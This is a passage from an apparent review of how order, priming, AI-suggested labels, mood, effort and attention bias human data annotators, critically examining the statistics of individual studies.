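If a classifier is right 75% of the time, the distance is therefore at least 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. In the experiment, the classifier was right for about 76% of people, so the distance was at least 51.3%.

For comparison, the remaining 238 people first read the name of an invented funder, either a nutrition foundation or a foundation for the recognition of cultures, and then all began with the food images. This technique, called framing, made no detectable difference, though five images came between the funder's name and the images used to measure the effect.

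A second experiment with 1,666 people avoided that problem by putting the framing directly before the shared images. It also added a stronger version of the framing, in which people read the purpose of the study and then had to pick it from a list. This time the first five images showed either food or kitchen objects, and the shared images showed both.

| What differed between the groups | First experiment | Second experiment |
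|---|---|---|
| First five images | 51.3% | 30.6% |
| Name of the funder | Not distinguishable from zero | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Purpose that people had to pick from a list | Not tested | 36.1% |

Looking at five earlier images changed people's labels about as much as telling them what the study was for and checking that they had understood. The effect faded as people worked. Newell and Ruths rotated the order of the shared images, which let them measure the distance at each position. It fell from 28.1% on the first shared image to 12.4% on the fifth.

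A distance of 51.3% can come from many small differences adding up, because the classifier saw all 25 labels that a person gave to the shared images. It does not mean that half of the labels changed. Suppose each label is a choice between two words, and the earlier images raise the share of people choosing the first word from 45% to 55%. The distance for a single label is then only 10%. But someone who counts which word appears more often among 25 independent labels would guess the group correctly 69% of the time, so the distance for the whole set is at least 39%.

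The direction of the change was also unexpected, because people who had just described five pictures of food wrote the word "food" less often. On the first shared image of the first experiment, they used it 56 fewer times than the other group, the largest drop for any word. Instead, they used more varied and more specific food words. Newell and Ruths suggest that after several pictures of food, people stop noticing that food is present and pay attention to what is particular to each dish.

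The experiments are large and well controlled, and the second confirmed the first with different images. They can't show whether the labels got worse, since "food" and "curry" are both correct, and an image-search company might prefer the more specific word. Five similar images in a row are unusual in a shuffled batch. Newell and Ruths think chance runs of two or three could have comparable effects, but they didn't test this.

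### Happy and unhappy faces in a shuffled batch

In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019) looked for the effect of such chance runs. They used an image generator to blend photographs of actors into faces that ranged from sad or angry to happy. Crowd workers rated each face on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.

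In the first of three tests, 49 annotators rated two sets of 40 faces. Each annotator saw one set in an order shared by everyone and the other in one of five shuffled orders. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.250 for the shared order and 0.219 for the shuffled orders. Agreement should be higher for the shared order if earlier faces influence ratings, because people who have just seen the same faces will make the same errors. But the gap is small, and the paper gives no significance test for it. On its other measure of disagreement, the difference between the orders was not statistically significant.

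The second test covered only the ratings of neutral faces. Shen and colleagues counted how many happy or unhappy faces in a row came just before each neutral face, and checked whether people rated it as happier after more happy faces. They found a statistically significant correlation in four of the ten orderings they tested. If order had no effect, ten tests would usually produce at most one such result.

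The four correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each neutral face appeared in the same place for everyone given the same ordering, and some of the "neutral" faces looked happier than others, with average ratings from 3.42 to 4.92. If one of the happier-looking faces followed several smiles, a correlation would appear without any priming. The paper also did not adjust for having run ten tests. Under the usual correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, only one of the four results would remain significant. Five of the ten correlations were negative or close to zero, and two of the negative ones narrowly missed significance.

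The third test controlled for differences between faces by showing each neutral face in both conditions. Some annotators saw it after two, three or four happy faces, and others saw it after the same number of unhappy faces. No single face's ratings differed significantly between the conditions, though with about ten ratings in each, only a large effect could have been significant. Depending on the length of the run, 50% to 58% of the neutral faces had a higher average rating after happy faces, and 31% to 43% had a lower one.

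The paper did not test all the faces together, but its percentages allow a rough check. The smallest numbers of faces that fit those percentages are 42, 30 and 24. If those numbers are right, 53 comparisons showed a shift towards the earlier faces (assimilation) and 35 showed a shift away from them (contrast). A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, even if all the comparisons were independent.

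Shen and colleagues also found that people's ratings of neutral faces resembled the rating they had given just before, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.13. They read this as evidence of priming and against the gambler's fallacy, which would make consecutive labels differ. A simpler explanation is that some people tend to give higher ratings than others, which would make each person's consecutive ratings alike even if no face affected the rating of the next.

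The paper concludes that some shuffled orders may significantly bias labels. Its data are compatible with a small shift towards the preceding faces but do not establish one. They also do not show that giving annotators the same order raises agreement.

### Judging search results

People who build search engines often ask annotators to judge whether each document in a long list is relevant to a query. Many of the documents in these experiments come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems for which the US standards agency NIST provides expert judgements.

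Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, had 82 people first judge a series of documents of high, medium or low relevance, depending on their group. Everyone then judged the same mixed set. According to *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), people who had started with low-relevance documents tended to give later ones higher scores, which is a contrast effect. Scholer and colleagues called it threshold priming because the early documents seem to set the level that a later one must reach to count as relevant. The participants came from one university and judged documents on only three topics that they knew little about. Experts with a firm idea of what a good document looks like may be harder to influence.

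In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) varied the order of the documents and the share that was relevant. They made six batches of 30 documents on one topic and gave each batch to 20 crowd workers. In three batches 10% of the documents were relevant, and in the other three 50% were. In each set of three, the relevant documents came first in one batch, came last in another and were mixed in with the rest in the third.

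Order made no significant difference when half the documents were relevant. When only three of the 30 were relevant, it affected precision (the share of documents marked relevant that were relevant). Precision was highest when the relevant documents came first and lowest when they came last. Accuracy and recall (the share of relevant documents that people found) followed the same trend, but those differences could be due to chance.

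Because only three documents were relevant, a few mistakes change precision a great deal. Someone who finds all three and wrongly accepts three others has a precision of 50% and an accuracy of 90%. Three more wrong acceptances reduce precision to 33% but accuracy only to 80%. The result also barely passed the paper's own significance test, with a p-value of 0.007 against a threshold of 0.008. Since the experiment covered only one topic and had no checks on careless work, the result is weak evidence for the paper's claim of a significant improvement in quality.

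People who saw 27 irrelevant documents first judged many of them relevant, much as the students in the blue-dot experiments widened their idea of blue when blue dots became rare. But they usually missed the three relevant documents at the end. Threshold priming predicts the opposite, since a relevant document should look especially good after 27 irrelevant ones. Perhaps these workers had never learned what a relevant document on the topic looked like.

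### First guesses and other people's votes

Unlike the earlier experiments, which showed annotators other items first, Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, changed what they knew or had already said about the item itself, again using TREC documents. With a plain screen showing one document at a time, crowd workers matched the expert label about 80% of the time.

To test anchoring, Eickhoff had some people guess whether a document was relevant before they could read it, based only on its age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index". They could change their answer once the document appeared. Their first guesses were right 49% of the time, as expected, and their final answers 67%, compared with 81% for people who saw everything at once. Accuracy did not fall when people saw the document first and the useless facts second.

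The 14-point drop would occur if people kept their blind guess for about 44% of documents and judged the rest as well as everyone else. Anchoring could explain this, but so could satisficing, since leaving an answer in place takes less effort than reading a document and changing it. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two, but a project that asks for a quick first impression runs the same risk either way.

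In a second test, the screen showed an invented count of how many of ten earlier annotators had called the document relevant. The higher the count, the more often people answered "relevant", regardless of the expert label, though counts between four and six made little difference. When Eickhoff then showed the real votes of earlier annotators, accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, apparently because people copied early mistakes. A majority vote cannot remove a mistake that most annotators have copied.

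Two further tests changed other parts of the screen. In one, people called 59% of documents relevant when the screen showed facts such as a document's age, but only 44% when those facts appeared as "unknown", although the facts were almost no help in judging relevance. In the other, people ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. They put a particular irrelevant document first 12% of the time when the other irrelevant document was unrelated to it, and 35% of the time when the other was similar but worse. Marketers call this the decoy effect. Ranking several chatbot answers involves the same kind of comparison, although Eickhoff did not test it.

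Eickhoff then ran every version on 4,500 pairs of queries and documents, with three annotators for each pair.

| What annotators saw | Accuracy against expert labels |
|---|---|
| Plain screen | 79% |
| Useless facts first, then the document | 63% |
| Earlier annotators' real votes | 69% |
| Some facts marked "unknown" | 70% |
| Three documents to rank, one of them a decoy | 71% |

The effect varied a lot between collections. Showing real votes lowered accuracy by 22 points on one collection of news articles but by only one point on two of the medical collections. The 22-point loss is surprisingly large because three people judge each pair, so an annotator has at most two earlier votes to copy. The paper contains no explanation for it. There is good evidence that showing earlier votes lowers accuracy, but how much it would do so in another project is unknown. Search systems trained on the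 anchored labels also ranked documents worse than systems trained on the plain-screen labels.

Hints from other people can affect some items more than others. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) asked crowd workers to describe photographs of bartenders, firefighters and police officers. Some also saw the same three "popular tags" next to every photograph: "smile", "strong" and "clever". Otterbacher had made these tags up. Workers who saw them used more subjective words for male bartenders and firefighters than for female ones, while workers who saw no tags showed no reliable difference by gender. White men who saw the tags also described other white men more subjectively than they described anyone else.

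If this is right, a hint that is identical for every item can still bias a dataset unevenly, because people are more likely to use it where it fits a stereotype. The evidence is limited. Each profession had only one photograph for each combination of race and gender, so the differences may reflect those particular pictures. Otterbacher also analysed the groups with and without tags separately, and a difference that is significant in only one group does not prove that the tags caused it.

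### Labels that a model fills in first

Many projects now have a model label the data first and ask people only to check the result. Developers call this pre-annotation, and the model's label acts as an anchor for every item.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared annotators who saw such suggestions with annotators who saw none. They had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The New York excerpts were about health and vaccination, and annotators could attach any of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in every condition. One group worked without suggestions. The others saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form.

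| Share of GPT-4's suggested labels chosen by | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators fully agreed with the model most often when its answers were already highlighted. Suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, had a similar but somewhat smaller effect.

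The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Annotators working alone found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's list found 19. A health department reading the second set of labels would think this motive was nearly five times as common as one reading the first set would.

The model's own score rose too. Schroeder and colleagues measured it with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases. A team that builds a test set from labels made with a model's suggestions will overestimate that model.

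Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than those who didn't.

This is strong evidence that suggestions change labels. It is less clear whether they make labels worse, because the experiment had no expert labels for comparison. With 20 labels to consider, people working alone may overlook some that apply, and a list of suggestions could remind them. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either did with the unaided annotators, which might mean that both models correctly applied labels that people missed, or that both made the same mistakes. To tell whether suggestions improve labels or make them worse, researchers need items with known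 answers and suggestions they know to be wrong.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 US crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement in the form "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the workers had to say whether it was correct. ("Scope" is the standard term for a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity.) Experts had already established the right values. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so they could decide which ones were wrong and in what way.

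They varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- Annotators who rejected a value either had to enter the right one or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Annotators either could or could not win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where everyone saw the same four wrong and three right suggestions.

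Annotators who had to enter the right value rejected fewer suggestions, whether the suggested values were wrong or right. Beck and colleagues had predicted that they would let more wrong values through, based on research showing that people taking surveys learn to avoid answers that lead to extra questions. The annotators who had to enter corrections had slightly higher raw accuracy, at 68% against 66%, but the two groups were equally accurate in a statistical model that accounted for annotators' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and working time.

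A general reluctance to reject suggestions improves accuracy when most suggestions are right and reduces it when most are wrong. A project with a good model could therefore require annotators to correct wrong suggestions and see accuracy rise, even though more of the model's mistakes end up in the data. Beck and colleagues propose having one person judge a suggestion and another correct it, so that the first gains nothing by accepting it.

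The quality of the first three suggestions did not meaningfully change how people handled the other seven. This part of the experiment is the closest to classic priming, and with so many participants, the result is good evidence against a large effect. Experience with a model could still matter, because annotators who failed to notice the early errors had no reason to become suspicious, and three tables may be too few to overcome an opinion that people already hold. The bonus made no difference either, perhaps because it was small and nine in ten people could not win it.

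Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers changed. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall than those who viewed AI more favourably, although they also rejected more correct values. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else that sceptics have in common could explain the difference.

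Detection also depended on the kind of error. Annotators caught 82% of values with a wrong digit and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. On one table, the suggestion was right but only someone who knew the rules could tell, and accuracy was 21%. Most people therefore rejected a correct suggestion, and they seem to have done so because they didn't know the answer. Trusting the machine too much would have led them to accept it.

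Every annotator saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made alone, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. Their tool also did not record the order in which each person saw the tables, and ten tables may be too few for tiredness to build up. Schroeder and colleagues had a group without suggestions but, unlike Beck and colleagues, no right answers. An experiment with both would show how many errors wrong suggestions add and how many right ones prevent.

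### Why some labels move towards earlier material and others away

Annotators' answers moved towards vote counts, their own blind guesses and a model's suggestions. Their answers moved away from earlier items when they scored documents more generously after poor ones and when they stopped writing "food" after five pictures of it. A plausible explanation is that a vote or a suggested label is a possible answer to the current question, so adopting it saves effort and may well be sensible. An earlier document doesn't answer that question, but annotators can still compare the current document with it, and an average document looks good compared with a poor one.

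In the picture experiments, people's ideas about what a label was for may also have affected what they wrote. People describing a series of images tend to mention what distinguishes each one, and after five plates of food, the word "food" no longer does that. If so, they saw the pictures the same way but changed their minds about what was worth mentioning. The instruction to write descriptive labels allows this, while a fixed list of categories would allow it much less.

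The faces fit this explanation least well, because the ratings leaned, if anything, towards the earlier faces. A run of smiles might briefly cheer up the annotator and so raise the next rating. The seven-point scale may also have reduced the contrast, since "extremely negative" and "extremely positive" have some meaning even to a person who has seen no other faces, while "relevant" has no obvious cut-off. Some neutral faces did show contrast, consistently looking happier after runs of two, three or four unhappy faces. Shen and colleagues suspect that features of the individual face determine the direction of the effect.

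All annotators usually see the same suggestion, so a wrong one can lead them to make the same error. Much of the contrast effect, however, averages out across the dataset if each annotator sees the items in a different order.

None of these experiments compared the two influences within one task, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by asking people to rate the same comments for hostility and separately varying the hostility of the previous comment and the score suggested on screen. If the explanation is right, a more hostile previous comment should lower the rating, and a higher suggested score should raise it.

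## Mood, emotional strain and attention in labelling work

Researchers can control what an annotator sees first more easily than they can control the annotator's mood or attention. Most studies of mood and attention ask people how they feel and compare the answers with their work. A few change these states directly, for example with a cheerful picture or an instruction to take more care. Interviews with annotators suggest how feelings might affect labels but cannot establish how often they do.

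### Mood and accuracy

In 2019 Mengdie Zhuang and Ujwal Gadiraju surveyed crowd workers about the part mood plays in their work and recorded the moods of workers doing information-finding tasks. Mood affected how engaged workers felt, through their sense of reward or accomplishment, but had no matching effect on their performance. Zhuang and Gadiraju called the task study an experiment, but they asked workers to report their existing moods rather than inducing moods.

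Gadiraju and Gianluca Demartini reported a different result the same year. In their information-finding tasks, workers in pleasant moods did significantly better than workers in unpleasant ones.

Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, included tasks closer to labelling. They asked 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick one of nine pictures to show their mood. About 74% chose a pleasant mood, 23% an unpleasant one and 3% a neutral one. Each worker then did one of four tasks: looking up a shop's rating on Google Maps, judging the sentiment of a shop review, reading distorted letters, or naming the animal in an image. Some worked on an ordinary web page, while others answered questions from a chatbot that was either brisk and enthusiastic or calm and polite.

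Qiu and colleagues report in their paper's summary that workers in pleasant moods produced results over 20% better. That figure comes only from the chatbot versions of one task, looking up shop ratings. With the enthusiastic chatbot, workers in pleasant moods were right 68% of the time and those in unpleasant moods 46%. With the polite chatbot, the figures were 63% and 43%. On the ordinary web page, workers in unpleasant moods scored 76%, higher than the happier workers scored with either chatbot. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people in a bad mood may dislike chatting. They report no significant difference in accuracy by mood for the sentiment and animal tasks, which are the most like everyday annotation.

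Even the differences on shop ratings are uncertain. Each version of each task had 50 workers, of whom only about 11 would have been in an unpleasant mood. Workers had to answer only five questions, so one mistake could lower a worker's score by 20 points. Both differences had p-values of about 0.03, but with four tasks and two chatbots there are eight possible comparisons of this kind, and the usual correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006.

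The small groups also make the other results hard to interpret. If scores on the sentiment task varied as much as scores on shop ratings, only a gap of nearly 20 points would have been significant. The study would probably have missed an effect of five or ten points, which would matter a great deal to a labelling project.

Mood was more consistently linked to how the work felt. Workers in pleasant moods reported more engagement with the enthusiastic chatbot on three of the four tasks. The gap was largest for naming animals, where they averaged 5.1 on a seven-point scale and workers in unpleasant moods averaged 3.8. With the polite chatbot, workers in pleasant moods rated the mental load of both text tasks about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. *Revealing the role of user moods in struggling search tasks* (2019) likewise found that people in unpleasant moods thought web searches were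 harder.

Workers in unpleasant moods reported feeling less engaged, but they sometimes did more optional work. When the polite chatbot asked them to judge reviews, they answered 10.8 optional questions on average, compared with 7.2 for workers in pleasant moods. The engagement ratings may also reflect mood-congruent judgement, since someone in a bad mood may give low ratings to any task.

### Reported moods and induced moods

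A reliable link between reported mood and accuracy would not prove that mood affected accuracy. A sleepless night or an unpaid bill may make a worker gloomy and could also affect the work in other ways. Poor work can also cause bad mood. Gadiraju and Demartini found that workers reacted most negatively when they had narrowly failed a screening test. In *Improving Reactions to Rejection in Crowdsourcing through Self-Reflection*, workers who reflected on their own work before learning that a client had rejected it reported feeling better afterwards, so the client's procedures can influence mood as well.

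In *Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Morris, Dontcheva and colleagues (2013) compared primed and self-reported happiness over three experiments. Workers primed to feel happy did better on creative tasks, while workers who said they felt happy did worse. Happiness alone would not explain these opposite results. A client who recruited people because they reported being happy would have received worse ideas. This is a reason for caution about schemes that choose annotators by mood, such as the one in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which assumes that psychologists' findings about mood carry over to annotation.

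An earlier paper on the same method, Morris, Dontcheva and Gerber's *Priming for Better Performance in Microtask Crowdsourcing Environments* (2012), argues that priming is unusually well suited to crowd work. Priming effects often fade quickly, which limits their use in most software, but a crowd task may be finished before the effect wears off.

In *Affective Computational Priming and Creativity*, Lewis, Dontcheva and Gerber (2011) asked 240 Mechanical Turk workers for at least ten unusual uses for a brick or a coin. Some workers saw a picture of a laughing baby, a hammer, or dead bodies after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and others saw no picture. The pictures appeared next to the instructions and throughout the task. Designers then rated each idea for originality from 1 to 5.

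Ideas for the brick were rated 2.76 on average with the baby and 2.58 with the hammer, and the gap for the coin was similar. But the photograph of dead bodies helped about as much as the baby, with averages of 2.85 for the brick and 2.71 for the coin, which happiness can't explain. For the coin, ratings were also not significantly higher with the baby than with no picture. The reported p-values seem to have been calculated as if every rating were independent, although each person supplied at least ten ideas and one person's ideas tend to be alike, so the differences are less certain than they look.

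In a second experiment, 27 people either drew on top of one of the pictures for a minute or had no picture, and then turned circles into sketches on a tablet. Their sketches averaged 2.65 for originality after the baby picture, 2.66 after the hammer picture and 2.03 with no picture. The hammer was the neutral picture, so something other than a better mood must account for much of the gain. With about seven people in each group, that may simply have been chance differences between the people in them.

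None of these experiments tested classification, and there are reasons to doubt that the result applies to it. Lewis and colleagues explain their findings by a theory that a good mood brings more ideas, and more varied ones, to mind. This helps someone listing uses for a brick, but may not help someone who needs only one suitable answer, such as whether a tweet is positive or negative. They also mention a suggestion by the psychologists Geir Kaufmann and Suzanne Vosburg that a good mood leads people to settle for an acceptable solution, while a bad mood leads them to look for the best one. If that is right, cheering annotators up would encourage satisficing. The experimental result is more likely to apply to annotators who write things for which the client wants variety, such as image captions or sample questions for a chatbot.

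*Influences of Mood on Information Seeking Behavior* randomly assigned 58 people to be put into a happy or a sad mood before a search task. The happier group tended to process more general information and the sadder group more specific information. Mood might similarly affect whether an annotator judges a comment by its overall tone or by a single word, but only a labelling experiment could confirm this.

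### Quick and careful labelling

Effort is easier to change than mood, because researchers can ask labellers for more of it. Chang, Yang and Igarashi (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles*, had 24 employees of a Japanese company label 300 small images each. The set had 100 images each of handwritten digits, clothes, and characters in an old cursive Japanese script that most modern readers find difficult. Every image had ten possible labels.

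Half of the participants had to work quickly and guess when unsure. A timer on their screen prompted them to choose after five seconds but did not force them to. The other half had no time limit and had to be as careful as possible. Both groups labelled the same images.

| | Digits | Clothes | Old script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, quick group | 97.6% | 72.1% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy, careful group | 97.6% | 76.8% | 60.1% |
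| Seconds per image, quick group | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Seconds per image, careful group | 2.8 | 4.2 | 6.1 |

Care improved accuracy significantly only for the clothes. The digits were so easy that even hurried people got nearly all of them right. With the old script, careful annotators took almost twice as long and scored two points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking longer doesn't give people knowledge they lack. On these figures, each additional correct label took about 24 seconds of extra work for the clothes and well over two minutes for the script.

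For the clothes, nearly all of the benefit came late. In the first 50 images, the careful group was 73.7% accurate and the quick group 73.2%. In the last 50, the careful group rose to 80% and the quick group fell to 71%, although the careful annotators were by then taking only about half a second longer per image. They may have used the early images to work out where a T-shirt ends and a pullover begins, and then applied those distinctions quickly. The software moved on after each answer, so they were not learning from corrections. If this explanation is right, a deadline does the most harm at the start of a job, when annotators are still working out what belongs in each category.

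Time spent was a poor guide to quality on the hardest images. In the second half of the old script, the careful group slowed from 5.2 to 7.0 seconds per image, while its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 57.3%, though this fall could be due to chance. These annotators were probably struggling, which a supervisor could have mistaken for care.

Chang and colleagues also told the careful group that its pay would be 1.5 times higher, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the instructions, the timer and the pay. Pay may have mattered least, since several of the studies that Beck reviewed found that higher pay did not necessarily improve quality. Each group had only 12 people, and most participants had never labelled data before. The sessions lasted less than an hour, which is too short to learn much about fatigue.

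Chang and colleagues also trained three simple models on each group's labels. For the clothes, models trained on the careful labels were two to five points more accurate on new images. The difference was negligible for the other two sets.

### Tracking where annotators look

An annotator's accuracy and the time they take reveal little about what they paid attention to. Eye tracking gives better evidence, but it usually requires special equipment and a lab visit. Mouse tracking is a cheaper substitute. The screen shows text only around the cursor, so the software can record which passages people read and in what order.

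*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked the mouse movements of people choosing which of several responses they preferred. They disproportionately skipped the later parts of the text, possibly to save effort. The method may itself have encouraged skipping, because uncovering each line with a cursor takes more work than normal reading, although earlier research found that mouse tracking and eye tracking produce closely matching results.

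If annotators skip the ends of answers, many of them could make the same serious error. Suppose one of two answers reads better but has a mistake in its last paragraph, and anyone who noticed the mistake would prefer the other answer. If each annotator has a 60% chance of stopping before that paragraph, a single annotator picks the flawed answer 60% of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 73% of the time. Two annotators would agree only 52% of the time. From the labels alone, this would look like an ordinary difference of taste.

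*TurkerGaze* (2015) used crowd workers' own webcams to track their eyes as they viewed images, and found that some did not view the images normally despite clear instructions. Before the researchers screened the results, the workers' gaze also clustered around the centre of the image more than that of people in a laboratory. To identify unreliable viewers, the researchers used images whose main object was far from the centre. The workers had nothing to label, so the study can't show whether those whose gaze wandered would also give more wrong labels.

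Medical researchers have mostly used gaze to produce labels. *Supporting Mitosis Detection AI Training with Inter-Observer Eye-Gaze Consistencies* (2024) combined the gaze of 3 to 14 people to mark dividing cells in microscope images, and compared the marks with pathologists' labels. *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (2024), a review, describes similar projects on tissue images and ultrasound scans. This approach relies on people looking at the relevant parts of the image. A study of inattention would instead need to follow the same annotators through a long session and check whether they make more errors when their gaze strays.

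Even a steady gaze does not guarantee attention, since people can run their eyes over a sentence while thinking about something else. Detecting this lapse would take another kind of measurement, such as recording brain activity, giving annotators a second task at the same time, or interrupting them to ask what they were thinking about.

### What hate-speech annotators say about mood

Interviews can reveal influences that researchers didn't think to measure. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine US crowd workers by video for about 45 minutes each. The workers shared their screens and talked through their decisions as they judged whether tweets were hate speech against women.

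One man in his thirties said his answers could depend on his mood that day. He might think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and choose "not hate speech". He added that something he had read could have the same effect.

This man's irritation would make him more lenient because it was aimed at people who take offence, whereas under mood-congruent judgement a bad mood should make a tweet seem more hostile. An annotator who was angry because they had just been insulted might judge tweets more strictly. If bad moods make some people stricter and others more lenient, average ratings could show no effect of mood even though many individual labels had changed.

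Averaging labels from several annotators would remove much of the effect of their daily moods, except perhaps when many of them have read the same upsetting news story that morning.

The man was describing what he might do, and nobody compared his labels on good and bad days. Researchers could check whether mood affects labels by asking the same people to relabel the same tweets on several days and recording their mood each time. Comparing each person only with themselves would rule out lasting differences between people, such as politics or personality, as an explanation, though a sleepless night could still cause both a bad mood and a careless label.

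Several other workers said they followed the client's instructions even when they disagreed with them, because a client who disliked their answers could refuse to pay. This pressure would limit the influence of mood. One worker said he would use his own idea of hate speech if the instructions only told him to "annotate hate speech", but would follow a definition if he had one. Mood therefore probably has most influence where the instructions are vague or a tweet is borderline. The man who mentioned his mood also wanted a third option for a tweet that felt aggressive but did not bother him. With only two labels available, he might have labelled such a tweet differently on another day.

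In a separate part of the study, 109 workers labelled 30 tweets each, and they disagreed a great deal. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Alpha was 0.15 when workers chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech". When they had five detailed categories of hate speech to choose from, alpha for the same distinction was 0.16, so the more specific definitions barely improved agreement.

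Hettiachchi and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure these workers' neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and low spirits, but did not measure their mood. Neuroticism had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.13) and a weak one with labelling more tweets as hateful (0.25). The weak correlation is consistent with the idea that gloomier people see more hostility, but a personality trait is different from a passing mood, and the study tested many traits at once, which makes chance correlations more likely.

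Self-reports are good evidence of what people notice about themselves, such as boredom, anger or a deliberate decision to label cautiously, but poor evidence of influences they do not notice. In Schwarz and Clore's weather experiment, for instance, people discounted the effect of the weather only after the interviewer drew their attention to the weather. An annotator who says that mood never affects their labels may be right, or may be unable to detect the effect.

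### Emotional strain from disturbing material

Another of the nine workers, a woman in her forties, had labelled hate speech before. On most tasks she "would just keep going", but on hate speech tasks she had to leave her computer about every 30 minutes because the work was exhausting, even when she managed to stay emotionally detached. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that other researchers have documented similar strain among paid and volunteer moderators.

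The fact that the work is upsetting does not prove that it changes the labels. The woman did not say that her labels got worse, and her breaks may have prevented that. But workers paid by the item lose money when they take breaks, so those who need the income may keep working in a state that would have led the woman to stop.

Distress could change labels in opposite directions. An upset annotator might become more alert to hostility or grow numb to it, or might answer quickly to get a threat off the screen. A survey that measures only distress cannot show which of these happens. Researchers would need to measure both distress and labels, preferably on items that calm annotators had also labelled.

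Deliberately upsetting people to find out how mood affects their labels is hard to justify. Qiu and colleagues considered it unethical to induce unpleasant moods in workers, although Lewis and colleagues had shown some of theirs a photograph of dead bodies. It would be more acceptable to study people who are going to label violent or hateful material anyway. Researchers could randomly assign each person to rate a set of ordinary product reviews either before or after that material. Because the reviews have nothing to do with hate speech, a difference between the two groups' ratings would be harder to explain as a simple contrast with the previous item. The difference could still come from tiredness, so a third group would need to do an equally long but harmless task before rating the reviews.

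Strain can also change a dataset by changing who labels it. One man told the interviewers that he abandoned tasks that conflicted with his values and moved on to something else. Suppose a project starts with ten annotators. Five are easily upset and flag 40% of comments as hateful, and the other five flag 20%, so the average is 30%. If four of the easily upset annotators quit, the average falls to about 23%, even though the remaining annotators judge comments as they did before.

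## Order effects found in existing label records

Researchers can also look for order effects in labels that a project has already collected. They need the order in which each annotator saw the items and an estimate of the right label for each one. Such records come from real work and can be very large. But nobody planned what annotators would see before each item, so a pattern in the labels often has more than one possible cause.

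Search engine researchers have found many such patterns. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed a large collection of crowd workers' judgements and found effects of fatigue, anchoring, switching between tasks, the time of day and the day of the week. Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, found strong evidence of anchoring in annotators' relevance judgements and in the logged behaviour of ordinary search users. Other researchers have looked for order effects within single batches of 10 to 100 items.

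### Predicting each label from the one before

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's label for one item helps to predict the same worker's label for the next. They used a regression, a method that finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others:

label = b₀ + b₁ × previous label + b₂ × gold label + random variation

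If workers judge each item on its own merits, the previous label adds nothing to the prediction and b₁ is zero. A positive b₁ means that labels shift towards the previous one, as expected from assimilation or anchoring, and a negative b₁ means that they shift away from it, as expected from contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

The regression includes the gold label because similar items can appear in a row by chance. If three hostile comments do, a perfectly accurate worker will give three matching labels. Mathur and colleagues also had to account for how generous or strict each worker was, since someone who gives everything a high score will produce similar scores in a row without any order effect. For yes-or-no tasks, they added the worker's share of "true" answers on other items to the regression, and for translation scores, they measured each score against the worker's own average.

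A positive b₁ does not prove that one item influenced the next, because a worker who slowly becomes stricter during a batch will also give neighbouring items similar labels. A negative b₁ is ambiguous too, because the regression leaves out the previous item's gold label, which would help to tell contrast from the gambler's fallacy.

### Opposite results for yes-or-no questions and ratings

Mathur and colleagues applied the method to datasets that other researchers had built with crowd workers. In the textual entailment task, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, in batches of 20. In the event-order task, they said which of two events happened first, in batches of 10. Ten workers labelled each batch, and experts had supplied gold labels.

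| Workers included | b₁, textual entailment | b₁, event order |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.102 (not significant) | 0.198 (not significant) |
| All except those who gave every item the same label | −0.192 | −0.511 |
| Those at least 60% accurate | −0.169 | −0.567 |

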